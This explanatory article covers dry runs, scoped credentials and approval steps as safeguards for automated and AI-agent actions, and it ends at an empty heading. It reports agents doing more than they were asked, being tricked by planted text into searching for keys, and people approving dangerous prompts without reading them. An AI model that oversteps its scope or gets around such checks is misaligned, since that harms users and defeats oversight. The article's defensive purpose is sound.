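# Dry runs, live runs and separate credentials as a safeguard for automated actions

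## What dry runs, live runs and credentials are

A dry run of a program works out what an action would do without making the change. A live run makes the change, such as moving money, deleting files or restarting servers. Programmers have used dry runs since at least the 1970s to check commands before trusting them. The practice matters more now that companies let software choose its own actions, because such software can delete data or pay the wrong people faster than anyone can step in. One safeguard is to do a dry run first and make the live run require a separate credential, such as a key that a bank or cloud service checks before it acts.

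### The basic terms

An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines agents by their ability to decide and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals".

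A tool is an operation that another system offers to the model, such as a database query or a request to a web service. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to outside systems, every tool has a unique name and a description of the inputs it takes. To act, the agent issues a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in the inputs, such as a request to refund $50 of payment 1182. The model only writes the request, and other software sends it. The receiving system then carries it out or refuses it, so a safeguard can intervene at several points.

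A side effect is any lasting change that a request causes, intended or not. Refunding a payment has a side effect, while looking one up normally has none that matters. The Model Context Protocol lets suppliers label their tools as read-only or destructive, and a tool without labels counts as possibly destructive. The labels are only hints, because a supplier can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files anyway, as the maintainers warned on the protocol's blog (2026). They advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox, a closed environment that the program cannot reach beyond.

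Staging is the copy of a system that a team uses for testing, and production is the system that real users depend on. How much freedom an agent gets often depends on which of the two it is working in. In its guidance for an agent that looks after cloud services, Microsoft recommends letting the agent act at once on problems in staging and report afterwards. For production, it recommends a review mode, in which the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to press "Approve" or "Deny". For example, the agent might propose restarting a slow application and warn of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime.

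A credential is a key, token or role that a system checks before it allows an action. The live credential is the one the real system requires before it will make the change. Each credential has a scope, the set of actions and resources that it allows. *API keys*, by the payments company Stripe, describes a secret key, which allows every operation, and a restricted key, which allows only the operations its owner has selected. Scope can also limit what an agent sees. For example, a server that follows the Model Context Protocol may list only the tools that the caller's credential permits.

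Microsoft controls an agent's mode and its permissions separately, and an action must satisfy both. The mode determines whether the agent must ask first, and the permission determines whether it can reach the resource at all. An agent in review mode that already has the permission can technically make the change, and only the software that runs the approval step stops it. An agent without the permission has to ask a user for temporary access, even in the mode where it otherwise acts alone.

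### Where the dry run comes from

An early written example of a dry run is in *Make*, a Bell Laboratories memo of August 1978 (Feldman, 1978). It describes a program that rebuilds software after a programmer has edited some of its files. Make compares the files' dates to find which are out of date, then runs the commands that recreate them. It is hard to predict which files these will be, because a change to one shared file can make a dozen others obsolete. The option `-n`, which Feldman labelled "No execute mode", prints the commands without running them. Feldman recommended it as a way to find out what make would do, and mentioned that it saves time but not that it could prevent damage.

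GNU's later version of make gives the same option the longer names `--just-print`, `--dry-run` and `--recon`. According to manpagez's copy of the manual, in *Instead of Executing Recipes*, make still executes some commands under this option, including any needed to update the instruction files it reads. Even one of the oldest dry runs therefore doesn't guarantee that nothing changes.

*rsync(1)*, the manual page for rsync, a program that copies files between machines, states that the itemised list of changes from a dry run will match that of the real run that follows, barring trickery and system failures, and that any other mismatch is a bug. Some other figures do differ. For example, a dry run reports too few bytes sent because it sends no file contents.

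When a dry run's output closely matches a live run's, users can also mistake the dry run for a live one. Shandelman (2020), in *Question/comment about -n (dry run) flag of rsync*, complained to the program's mailing list of repeatedly discovering, sometimes after very long jobs, that nothing had happened because it was a dry run. The output looked the same as a live run's, so Shandelman asked for a warning on the last line.

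### Four ways to keep the modes apart

The simplest method is a flag in the request. Kubernetes, a system that runs software across groups of machines called clusters, accepts the parameter `dryRun=All` on any request to create, change or delete something. The server fills in default values, validates the request, runs the usual checks and returns the finished object, but does not save it (Kubernetes, 2019). The server therefore enforces the dry run, but only when the request includes the flag. Under Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for the feature, a request without the parameter makes the real change, so omitting it by mistake turns a dry run into a live run.

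The flag also fails if some part of the server ignores it. The Kubernetes designers foresaw this for add-ons that inspect requests. If an add-on has not declared support for dry runs, the server rejects the whole request instead of risking a side effect. In OpenShift, Red Hat's product based on Kubernetes, users who asked for a dry run of deleting an image tag (a label for a packaged piece of software) really deleted the image, according to Red Hat's *Release notes*. Red Hat fixed the command in version 4.20, which it released on 21 October 2025 with its advisory *RHSA-2025:9562* (2025). A separate report, Red Hat's bug OCPBUGS-62875, describes the same fault when users create a tag. The fault occurred because nobody had connected the flag to the part of the server that stores images.

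Many teams instead point the program at the address of a staging system, where it can take any action. If staging and production accept the same credentials, this separation depends on a name in a configuration file or on a command line, and nothing enforces it when a request is sent. In their talk *Zero Touch Prod*, Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) gave the example of an engineer who means to shut down a service in a cluster that is serving no users but shuts it down in a production cluster. The causes they listed were a typo in the cluster's name, a wrong command in the clipboard and the wrong terminal window. In each case, production received a valid request from someone entitled to send it. Firewalls and separate credentials can catch the error, but the protection then comes from them and not from the address.

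Stripe uses separate sets of keys for its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and its live mode. The prefixes `sk_test_` and `sk_live_` identify them. Stripe's servers enforce the separation, where the agent's code cannot change it, and objects in one mode are not accessible from the other. Forgetting a key is less dangerous than forgetting a dry-run flag, because a request without a key fails, according to Stripe's reference pages.

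A live key in the wrong place defeats this arrangement. If someone pastes it into the test configuration, every test becomes a live run, and if someone leaves it in a file that the agent can read, the agent can pick it up. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), an account of how the code-hosting company secures its agents, points out that automated jobs commonly keep keys in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can read. An agent with access to a command line can search them, and an attacker can trick it into doing so by planting text in a web page or a bug report.

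GitHub uses the remaining method, in which only a separate program holds the live credential. The agent has no secrets. It can read the code repository, but it can only record proposed changes, not make them. After the agent exits, other programs drop any kinds of change that the workflow's author did not allow, enforce a maximum number (such as three proposed code changes per run) and remove unwanted content such as web links. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a separate job with write permission carries out the remaining requests only after this filtering.

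Google uses a related design, called safe proxies, for its own engineers. An engineer sends a command to the proxy, which logs it, checks that the engineer belongs to the right group, waits for a second person's approval if the command is sensitive, and then runs it. The production servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies. The proxy acts under the caller's identity and adds no authority of its own, but its effect on a stray command is similar. Such proxies now offer only a predefined set of commands, according to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*.

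Here the intermediary enforces the restrictions, and the target system refuses requests from anyone else. The main weakness is then in the intermediary's rules. Google lists the access policy as a possible source of errors, and the proxy as a single point of failure and an attractive target for attackers. The intermediary also can't determine what the sender intended. Google built one of its proxies because a command with an incorrect selector, the part that specifies which machines it applies to, could stop several services at once. A proxy that checks only the sender's identity would pass that command on. Requiring a second person's approval, or limiting how many machines can restart at a time, gives people a chance to notice the mistake.

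### An example: 40 refunds or 4,000

In a hypothetical case, a shop has charged 40 customers twice for a $50 order and asks an agent to refund each customer's second charge. The agent writes a filter to find those payments. The filter should select a payment only if it repeats an earlier one by the same customer, but the agent leaves out that condition, so the filter selects all 4,000 of that day's $50 payments.

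Suppose the agent begins with a dry run. For its own agents, GitHub's *Staged Mode* sets out a preview that lists each operation in full and closes with the number of operations and a statement that nothing was created. A refund preview on that pattern would look like this:

```
DRY RUN: refund duplicate charges
Refunds to issue if dry-run mode is off: 4,000

Refund 1      payment 000017   customer 5521   $50.00
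Refund 2      payment 000018   customer 0934   $50.00
Refund 3      payment 000021   customer 7706   $50.00
...
Refund 4000   payment 009862   customer 3310   $50.00

Total: $200,000.00
Refunds issued: 0
```

Each line looks right on its own, with a real customer, a real payment and the expected amount. The error shows only in the count and the total, and a reader will notice it only if they remember that these should be 40 and $2,000.

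In a live run, the agent sends 4,000 tool calls to the payment company. Each refund has its own commit, the moment when a proposed change takes effect, so money starts to leave with the first call. If somebody notices the mistake and stops the run halfway, the agent has already issued 2,000 refunds. If nobody notices, the 40 customers get their money back, but the agent also refunds 3,960 payments that were correct.

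The risk of that outcome depends on how the shop separates the modes. If a flag is the only barrier, the agent can issue the refunds by omitting it once. A Stripe sandbox key would prevent the refunds, but the agent could not use it to read the real payments and produce the list above. For that, the agent needs a live key that allows reading payments but not refunding them. Stripe also lets an account owner tag a restricted key as belonging to an agent. By default, a designated reviewer must then approve high-risk actions, including refunds, before they take effect. These measures do not fix the filter, and a reviewer who approves the batch after reading only the first three lines still authorises all 4,000 refunds.

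### What people disagree about

Designers of such systems disagree on two questions. One is whether they can trust the preview, which depends on fidelity, or how closely a dry run's results match those of the live run. The list above is useful because the dry run applied the faulty filter to the shop's real payments. If the dry run had used a test copy containing only 40 sample duplicates, the same filter would have selected exactly 40, and the preview would have looked correct.

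The other question is whether the agent can start a live run without permission, for instance by dropping a flag, finding a key in a file or calling a program that approves every request it receives. Answering one question well does not settle the other. An agent that holds the live credential can skip even the most accurate dry run. Guarding the credential carefully also helps little once a misleading preview has led a reviewer to release it.

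Practitioners also disagree. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol report that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmation requests as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more detailed labels on what each tool does. Other engineers rely less on previews and credentials and more on checks at the moment of execution and ways to undo changes afterwards.

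## The case for relying on an accurate preview

Accidental damage often happens because a command does something other than what the person running it expected. On one view, the best protection is a tool that shows the exact change before making it, so that someone who knows what the result should be can spot an error and stop.

HashiCorp argued for relying on a preview in the post that launched Terraform, its program for creating and changing servers, databases and other infrastructure to match a written configuration. The company wrote that with a preview, "you know exactly what Terraform will do to your infrastructure", and it considered the feature necessary for changing real systems. Kubernetes developers similarly wrote that their own dry run had finally let people understand the changes going into their clusters.

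Mistakes by coding agents lend the argument some support. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the command line reads an unescaped `~` as that directory. The command looked harmless, but a list of the files it was about to delete would have revealed the mistake. Approval prompts that showed the command but not its effect on files contributed to the problem in 31 of the reports, and automatic filters that judged commands by their text rather than their effect on files contributed in 52.

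### Four depths of dry run

Dry runs vary in how much of the real work they do, and each can reveal only the mistakes that show up in the part it runs.

The shallowest kind of dry run prints a request without sending it. kubectl, the command-line program for Kubernetes, does this with the option `--dry-run=client`. A reader can check the printed request for typing errors, but the server might still fill in missing settings, change others or reject the request. For example, a local dry run can't catch an invalid name for a custom resource, a type of object that users add to Kubernetes, because only the server checks those names. The Kubernetes developers pointed this out when they announced the server's dry run.

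Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a dry run that checks permissions without carrying out the request. On EC2, which rents out virtual servers, a request with the `DryRun` option always returns an error. According to AWS, the error is `DryRunOperation` if the caller has the necessary permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. On KMS, which manages encryption keys, the option also checks that the request's inputs are valid, according to AWS's *Testing your permissions*.

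On 1 September 2026, AWS added the option to Kinesis, which carries streams of data between programs. Before that, customers had no safe way to test whether a program could write to a stream. AWS's *Amazon Kinesis Data Streams now supports a dry run feature* (2026) describes a common workaround of sending a record larger than the maximum size. The request would pass the permission check and then fail. But if AWS raised the limit, the test record would be written to the real stream, where users cannot delete single records.

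The new option checks the caller's permission, the inputs and whether the stream exists, without reading or writing any data. According to AWS's *Test your permissions and request inputs with dry run*, it does not check the separate permission to use a customer's own encryption key. A request can therefore pass the dry run and still fail on an encrypted stream.

Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, tried the Kinesis dry-run feature two days after its release. *I Tried Out "DryRun," the New Feature Now Supported by Kinesis* (2026) reports that the stream was still empty after 176 dry runs. But AWS's command-line program returned the same exit code, 254, whether the dry run passed or AWS denied permission, so a script or agent must read the name of the error to tell which happened. AWS also allows only one dry run per second on each stream. When Classmethod sent 60 small records in about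 five seconds, all 60 live requests succeeded, but 28 of 60 dry runs hit the limit and failed.

A permission check shows whether the caller is allowed to act, but not what the action would change. In the refund example, an agent with permission to issue refunds would pass the check 4,000 times.

In a dry run, Kubernetes puts a request through all the server's checks without saving the result. But kubectl sends a separate request for each object, so the dry run shows each result on its own. Terraform, by contrast, computes a plan that covers the whole set of changes.

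| Kind of dry run | How it works | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Local printing | The program builds the request and prints it | Mistakes in the request itself |
| Permission check | The server checks the caller's permission, and in some services the inputs, then stops | Missing permissions and invalid inputs |
| Full server checks | The server processes the request up to the point of saving | Rejections by policy, and the final form of each object |
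| Plan | The program compares what exists with what the user wants | The whole set of changes, including unexpected deletions |

### A Kubernetes dry run, stage by stage

Suppose a developer wants to run 30 copies of a web application instead of 3. The developer sends a patch, a request that contains only the changed setting, and adds `dryRun=All`. Under the current Kubernetes documentation, everything except the final storage step then runs as it would in a live run:

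1. The server checks that the developer has permission to make the change. The rule is the same as for a live run.
2. It loads the application's current settings and merges the patch into them. Merging can have surprising results, such as a list in an unexpected order.
3. It fills in default values for any settings that the developer left out.
4. It passes the result to admission controllers, components that inspect requests before the server saves anything. Some of them can change the request, for example by adding a logging program to every copy of the application.
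5. It checks that the altered object has a valid structure, and further admission controllers accept or reject it. If the company has a controller that refuses more than 20 copies, the dry run fails here, just as the live run would.
6. In a live run, the server would now save the object. In a dry run, the storage code skips the write and reports success. It still returns the usual error if, for example, a request tries to create an object that already exists.

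If the request passes, the developer receives the finished object and the normal status code. A few values, such as random names and creation times, will probably differ in the live run. The dry run also stops before saving the object, so other parts of Kubernetes don't start 27 more copies.

A dry run that skips the write can still change things, because some admission controllers make changes of their own. The quota controller, for example, subtracts each request from the amount a team can still use. The design document therefore called for developers to check every built-in controller, adapt those with side effects and add a signal that identifies dry-run requests to controllers.

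The developers could not do this for webhooks, which are admission controllers that other people write and run as separate services. A webhook might add each new application to a company's inventory, and the Kubernetes server can't prevent or undo that. Calling the webhook during a dry run might therefore cause a real change, but skipping it might make the preview wrong, because the webhook could have altered or rejected the request.

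The server therefore rejects dry runs that involve a webhook whose author has not declared its side effects. The author declares them by setting a field called `sideEffects` to `None` if the webhook never changes anything else, or to `NoneOnDryRun` if it makes changes but skips them during dry runs. The server does not verify the declaration, so an author's mistake can still cause a side effect.

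The developers also had to change how people ask for a dry run. kubectl originally had a plain `--dry-run` flag, which was either on or off and only printed the request locally. The developers later added a server-side dry run with a separate flag, `--server-dry-run`. They learned that people had trouble finding this flag, even though it often did what they expected from a dry run. Someone who used the plain flag could easily think the server had checked a request that it had never received.

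In version 1.18, kubectl began replacing both flags with a single one that takes a value. `--dry-run=client` prints the request locally, `--dry-run=server` runs the server's checks, and `--dry-run=none` makes the real change. During the transition, the plain flag kept its old local meaning and produced a warning, so existing scripts behaved as before.

Another risk is that someone writing a request to the server directly will write `?dryRun` and forget `=All`. The server then treats the parameter as empty and makes the real change.

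### Terraform's plan and apply

The command `terraform plan` reads the current state of the resources that already exist, compares it with the configuration and lists the actions that would make the two match, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*. In the launch post, the plan for enlarging a server looks like this:

```
~ digitalocean_droplet.web
    size: "512mb" => "1gb"
```

The `~` means Terraform will update the server in place rather than destroy and recreate it. Destroying and recreating a database can erase its data.

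If a user runs `terraform apply` by itself, Terraform makes a new plan, shows it and asks for confirmation. A team can instead save a plan to a file with `terraform plan -out=tfplan`, review it and then run `terraform apply tfplan`, which carries out the actions in the file. For automated changes to production, HashiCorp's *Upgrading to Terraform v0.10* says teams should always save the plan and get approval before applying it.

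Suppose a reviewer approves a plan on Monday that adds one server. That evening, a colleague removes an old database from the configuration. If the automated system makes a new plan on Tuesday and applies it without another review, Terraform deletes the database, although the reviewer saw only the new server. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* warns that a new run can make changes that nobody could review. Applying Monday's saved plan avoids this because it contains only the actions the reviewer saw.

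It is safer for a reviewer to approve a fixed list of 40 refunds than the filter that produced it. If the agent reruns the filter after approval, it could include payments the reviewer never saw.

A saved plan can become outdated, so Terraform checks it before applying it. Terraform keeps a record of the infrastructure it manages, called the state, and gives each new version a higher serial number. A user of HashiCorp's forum, replying to kansberry in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explained that the plan file stores the serial number of the state it was based on. If that number was 41 and the latest state is 42, Terraform rejects the plan as stale. It also rejects a plan if the versions of its plugins have changed. Satish B (2026) reported this error from an automated run, in *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file)*.

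These checks miss changes that somebody makes to a server by hand, because such changes do not alter Terraform's state or its serial number. HashiCorp advises teams to prevent manual changes and to approve runs promptly.

Terraform also does not ask for confirmation before applying a saved plan, even if the plan deletes resources. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that passing the plan file counts as approval. The team's own system must therefore ensure that it applies the file the reviewer approved. HashiCorp recommends keeping only one plan awaiting approval at a time, partly because applying one plan invalidates any others based on the same state.

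### The objection that people approve without reading

Even an accurate preview won't prevent mistakes if people approve it without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, where people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention.

The largest published test is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. To measure errors, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check that uses a model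 to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default in its own product. The testers were also in a test environment, where their own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own work, they would still approve most of them.

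Many people turn the prompts off altogether. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Automatic approval by the user was part of the cause in 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied.

Reducing the number of prompts does not necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in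 the group that used them.

The main reason was that people rarely committed to a decision in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved the actions when prompted. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, about 60% of the total, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. Some of these approvals may have been given because participants liked what the agent proposed, not through oversight.

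Even people who look carefully can miss errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, found that participants ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors in a long display of an agent's steps. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

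### Short diffs, automatic rules and safer defaults

Defenders of previews can reply that much of this evidence concerns bad previews. Zhong and colleagues found that approval prompts show commands rather than their effects. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. It rated plans and diffs (lists of the differences between two versions) as the most informative displays.

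Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to plans than to requests to run individual commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of those requests. However, these plans describe how the agent intends to do a task, and a user may reject one because they prefer another approach. The difference suggests that people read plans, but it does not show that they catch dangerous mistakes in them.

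The full object that Kubernetes returns from a dry run can be long, and a reader may struggle to find the one setting that changed. The command `kubectl diff` compares the dry run's result with the current object and prints only the differences, including any that webhooks introduced.

Zhong and colleagues built a similar preview for agents that run arbitrary commands, whose effects are hard to compute in advance. Their file system, YoloFS, lets the agent run a command but keeps its changes separate from the real files. The user then sees a list of all the changes from the session and decides whether to commit them, which the agent cannot do itself. In one example, the list shows that a script added an attacker's key to the file that controls who can log in, and deleted a security log.

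YoloFS holds an agent's changes to files until the user reviews them. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could see the effects of each command noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent took the changes to be part of the task, but they were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS matched the usual 99% success rate with fewer interruptions. However, it can only hold back changes to files. It cannot undo the leak of a password the agent has already read, so it asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

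An effect-based preview can also reveal a problem that permissions don't prevent. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within the permissions they were given but did more than they were asked. A list of changes would at least show the extra work.

Software can also check a preview, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. Terraform can return a different exit code depending on whether a plan contains changes, so a script can stop if there are changes when there should be none. Terraform Enterprise, the version for large organisations, converts every plan into structured data for automatic policy checks, according to HashiCorp's *Destroy Runs fail with Failed to marshal plan to json*. A team could use such checks to block any plan that deletes a production database. In the refund example, a rule that stops any batch of more than 100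 refunds would catch the faulty filter even if every human reviewer missed it, but it would not catch a batch of 40 refunds to the wrong customers.

Anthropic's automatic check also benefits from information about a command's effects. Before the agent runs a command that could discard uncommitted changes, the check receives a list of the files that contain them. The check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. HashiCorp likewise recommends manual review of any plan that could destroy infrastructure, unless the team can tolerate downtime.

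This combination seems to me the strongest form of the case for previews.

 Software applies fixed limits to every change, and people read only the short list of changes that matter most.

Finally, a tool can show the preview by default, so nobody has to remember to ask for it. Early versions of `terraform apply` made changes without asking. Version 0.10 added an option to show the plan and wait for confirmation, but HashiCorp left it off at first to avoid breaking existing scripts. It became the default in the next version, according to HashiCorp's *Upgrading to Terraform v0.11*. If Terraform needs confirmation but its prompts are turned off, it stops without making changes. Forgetting an option therefore leads to a preview or a failed run in Terraform, but to a live change in Kubernetes.

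A safe default protects against forgetting the preview, but not against an agent that chooses to skip it. Anyone who can run `terraform apply` can add `-auto-approve`, which applies the changes without a confirmation prompt.

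## The case for keeping the live credential separate

A dry-run flag only indicates that a run shouldn't make changes, and a program that holds the live credential can leave the flag out. A second view is therefore that the credential should provide the protection. During a dry run, the program gets a credential that can't make changes, so any live action fails, even if nobody predicted the mistake that caused it.

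Separation doesn't correct a wrong proposal. It only ensures that the mistake remains a proposal until someone with the live credential acts on it.

### Two roles for one Terraform run

HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service for running Terraform, can use different credentials for the plan and apply phases of a run. On AWS, a company can give each phase its own role, a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily.

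The run doesn't need a permanent AWS key. Instead, HCP Terraform issues a signed token that describes the run. HashiCorp's *Workload identity* compares the token to an identity card that other systems can check for forgery. It contains the run's ID and a line called the subject, which names the organisation, the project, the workspace (the set of infrastructure that the run manages) and the phase. In HashiCorp's example, the subject for an apply is:

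```
organization:my-org:project:Default Project:workspace:my-workspace:run_phase:apply
```

HashiCorp's *Use dynamic credentials with the AWS provider* explains how to set up the AWS side. A run then gets its permissions as follows:

1. HCP Terraform signs the token with its private key and sets an expiry time based on the time limit for the phase. The token in HashiCorp's example lasts five minutes.
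2. The run sends the token to AWS and asks for a role. During the plan it asks for the plan role, and during the apply it asks for the apply role.
3. AWS checks the signature with HCP Terraform's public key. If someone has changed `plan` to `apply` in the token, the signature no longer matches.
4. AWS compares the subject with the role's trust policy, which sets the conditions for taking on the role. The apply role's policy accepts only a subject that ends in `run_phase:apply`.
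5. If everything matches, AWS grants access for the length of the phase. Each role also has a permissions policy, which determines what the run can do. The company lets the plan role read, and lets the apply role also create, change and delete.

Suppose a faulty plugin tries to delete a database while Terraform is still planning. AWS denies the request because the plan role has no permission to delete. If the plugin requested the apply role, AWS would deny that too because the plugin's token contains `run_phase:plan`.

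The trust policy must check more than the phase. HashiCorp tells companies to check at least the organisation's name and the token's audience (the system the token is for). If the policy doesn't check the name, any other organisation on HCP Terraform could access the company's cloud resources.

### How teams lose the separation

Teams that want the same permissions in the plan and apply phases can use a shortcut from HashiCorp, which replaces the exact phase in the trust policy with a wildcard, `run_phase:*`. AWS then accepts a token from either phase, so if the role can write, the plan can write too. A team that copies the shortcut without noticing this gets no warning, because its plans and applies all succeed.

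A missing setting can have the same result. The team enters the two roles in the settings `TFC_AWS_PLAN_ROLE_ARN` and `TFC_AWS_APPLY_ROLE_ARN`. If either is missing, HCP Terraform falls back to a shared role in `TFC_AWS_RUN_ROLE_ARN`. If a team creates a read-only plan role but forgets to enter it, HCP Terraform requests the shared role for plans. If that role can write and its trust policy accepts both phases, every plan has permission to change production. If its trust policy accepts only applies, AWS refuses the request and the team finds the mistake. A team can avoid the problem by entering both specific roles and leaving the shared one empty.

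Saved plans can also make it difficult to use different roles for plan and apply. Terraform connects to AWS through a plugin called a provider, and a saved plan file includes the provider's settings, which may name a role. A user called suzuki-shunsuke, who managed several AWS accounts, described this problem in *How can we change provider settings during terraform apply with plan files?* on HashiCorp's forum. The plan file had already fixed the roles, and Terraform rejected the attempt to change them with the error "Can't set variables when applying a saved plan".

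Another participant suggested supplying the credentials through environment variables, outside the configuration. This approach did not suit a user who needed several roles at once. The other suggestion was an ephemeral variable, whose value the user supplies again when applying the plan, and can change then. suzuki-shunsuke tested one and found that Terraform accepted a new value with a saved plan. The other participant confirmed that provider settings can use such variables.

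When the plan file fixes a read-only role, the apply fails safely with an error. However, only teams that separate their roles run into this problem, and they can easily avoid it by giving one role write access and using it for both phases. They would still apply exactly the plan that someone reviewed, but would lose the protection of a separate credential.

### The fault of September 2024

On 10 September 2024, HCP Terraform put the wrong run phase in some tokens. At 19:14 UTC, HashiCorp warned in *HCP Terraform Dynamic Credentials failure to assume role based on run phase* (2024) that customers whose roles depended on the phase might see authentication errors. It announced a fix 34 minutes later and declared the problem resolved at 22:03.

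The reported effect was therefore to block runs, and HashiCorp did not report any run that gained permissions it should not have had. This is the likely result of using two roles, because AWS grants a role only if it matches the phase in the run's token. AWS would refuse an apply whose token was wrongly labelled `plan`, because the run would still request the apply role, and it would likewise refuse a plan whose token was wrongly labelled `apply`.

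A wrong label could still, in principle, have allowed a change. If the faulty plugin from the earlier example had received a plan token labelled `apply`, it could have used it to request the apply role. AWS would have had no basis for rejecting the request, because it can verify that HCP Terraform issued the token but not that the label is correct.

Teams that used the wildcard would not have noticed the fault, because their trust policies ignore the phase. The stricter arrangement caused some of its users' runs to fail that evening.

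### Test keys and live keys

Terraform's plan role reads the real system. Test credentials, such as Stripe's sandbox keys, work only in a simulation.

For an agent that needs real data, the closest equivalent of the plan role is a live restricted key that can only read. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* recommends restricted keys especially for AI agents. A new key starts with no permissions, and its owner sets each type of resource to "None", "Read" or "Write". If an agent with a read-only key tries to issue a refund, Stripe returns an error that identifies the missing permission. This helps developers, but it also makes it easy for someone in a hurry to add write permission just to clear the error.

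Stripe also has a partial remedy for a live key that someone pastes into a test configuration. The owner can attach an access policy that limits the key to certain internet addresses, such as those of the production servers. If a staging server at another address uses the key, Stripe blocks the request and notifies the owner. The policy does not help if the agent runs on a production server.

Alpaca, a brokerage whose customers trade through their own software, offers a simulation called paper trading. Alpaca's *Paper Trading* explains that the simulation fills orders at real-time prices without sending them to an exchange. The paper and live services have different addresses and credentials, and Alpaca's *Authentication* explains that neither service accepts the other's credentials. Because changing only the key or only the address produces an error, a user would have to change both to trade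 real money by mistake.

Alpaca's command-line program combines separate live credentials with a dry-run flag. According to Alpaca's *Trading CLI*, paper trading is the default, and live trading needs both live keys and a setting that turns it on. The `--dry-run` flag previews an order without submitting it. Once a user has turned on live trading, an order command without this flag submits a real order. The program never asks for confirmation, even for `alpaca position close-all`, which sells everything in the account.

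Alpaca uses the same defaults in its tool server for AI agents. To go live, the user must enter live keys and change `ALPACA_PAPER_TRADE` to `false`.

The separation is weaker for apps that connect through OAuth, a standard that lets customers give an app access to their account without sharing their keys. The examples in Alpaca's *Using OAuth2 and Trading API* send the same token to the live and paper addresses. An Alpaca employee confirmed to DisguisedDonkey in the company forum thread *Paper endpoint for token generation not working anymore?* that one token works for both. An app that uses the wrong address can therefore place a real order instead of a simulated one. Alpaca's command-line program restricts browser logins to paper trading until the company has made the process more secure, according to a comment in its code (Alpaca's *oauth*, 2026).

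TradeZero, another broker, instead uses one address for both paper and live trading. TradeZero's *Account Types* explains that the key alone selects the mode. A program with a paper key can't reach the live account, but a program that loads the live key by mistake trades real money with no other sign that anything has changed. TradeZero therefore recommends that programs ask the server for the account's type before every order. They should treat any answer other than "Paper" as live, because some live accounts return words such as "Margin" or "Cash".

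### Borrowing a person's permission

An agent that investigates problems may need to read all the time but make changes only occasionally. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud services, can temporarily use a person's permissions to make those changes.

The owner first chooses a permission level. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, the Reader level lets the agent view resources and logs, while the Privileged level also lets it change resources. The owner separately sets the run mode for each type of incident or scheduled task. When the agent wants to make a change, the result depends on both:

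| Run mode | The agent has the permission | The agent lacks the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Review | It asks for approval, then makes the change | It asks for approval, then asks to borrow a person's permission |
| Autonomous | It makes the change at once | It asks to borrow a person's permission |

A new agent also has an overall limit, which Microsoft sets to review by default. Nobody can switch any task to autonomous mode until someone raises that limit. Microsoft suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching only the tasks whose proposals people consistently approve.

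Suppose a user asks a Reader-level agent to give an application more capacity. The agent tries the command under its own identity, and Azure refuses. The agent shows the user the error and offers to run the command again with the user's credentials. Only someone with the Administrator role can accept. The button to accept is labelled "Grant permissions", while the button for an action the agent already has permission to take is labelled "Approve action". An attentive Administrator can therefore tell when the agent would be using their credentials.

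The same role also separates the person who asks from the person who approves. In an example from Microsoft, an engineer without the Administrator role asks the agent to fix a configuration problem. The agent drafts a plan but can't carry it out until a manager with the role approves.

Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* states that the agent returns to its own identity after the operation. But in a longer investigation, according to Microsoft, the agent reuses the borrowed credential for every operation in that task. It does not carry the credential over to other tasks, but an Administrator who agrees to one restart may also be lending their authority to later commands in the same investigation.

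The Reader level also allows some changes. Every agent Microsoft sets up this way can acknowledge and close alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription (the customer's Azure account or a large division of it). A Reader-level agent could mistakenly close an alert that would have warned staff of a real problem.

### A credential for one approved action

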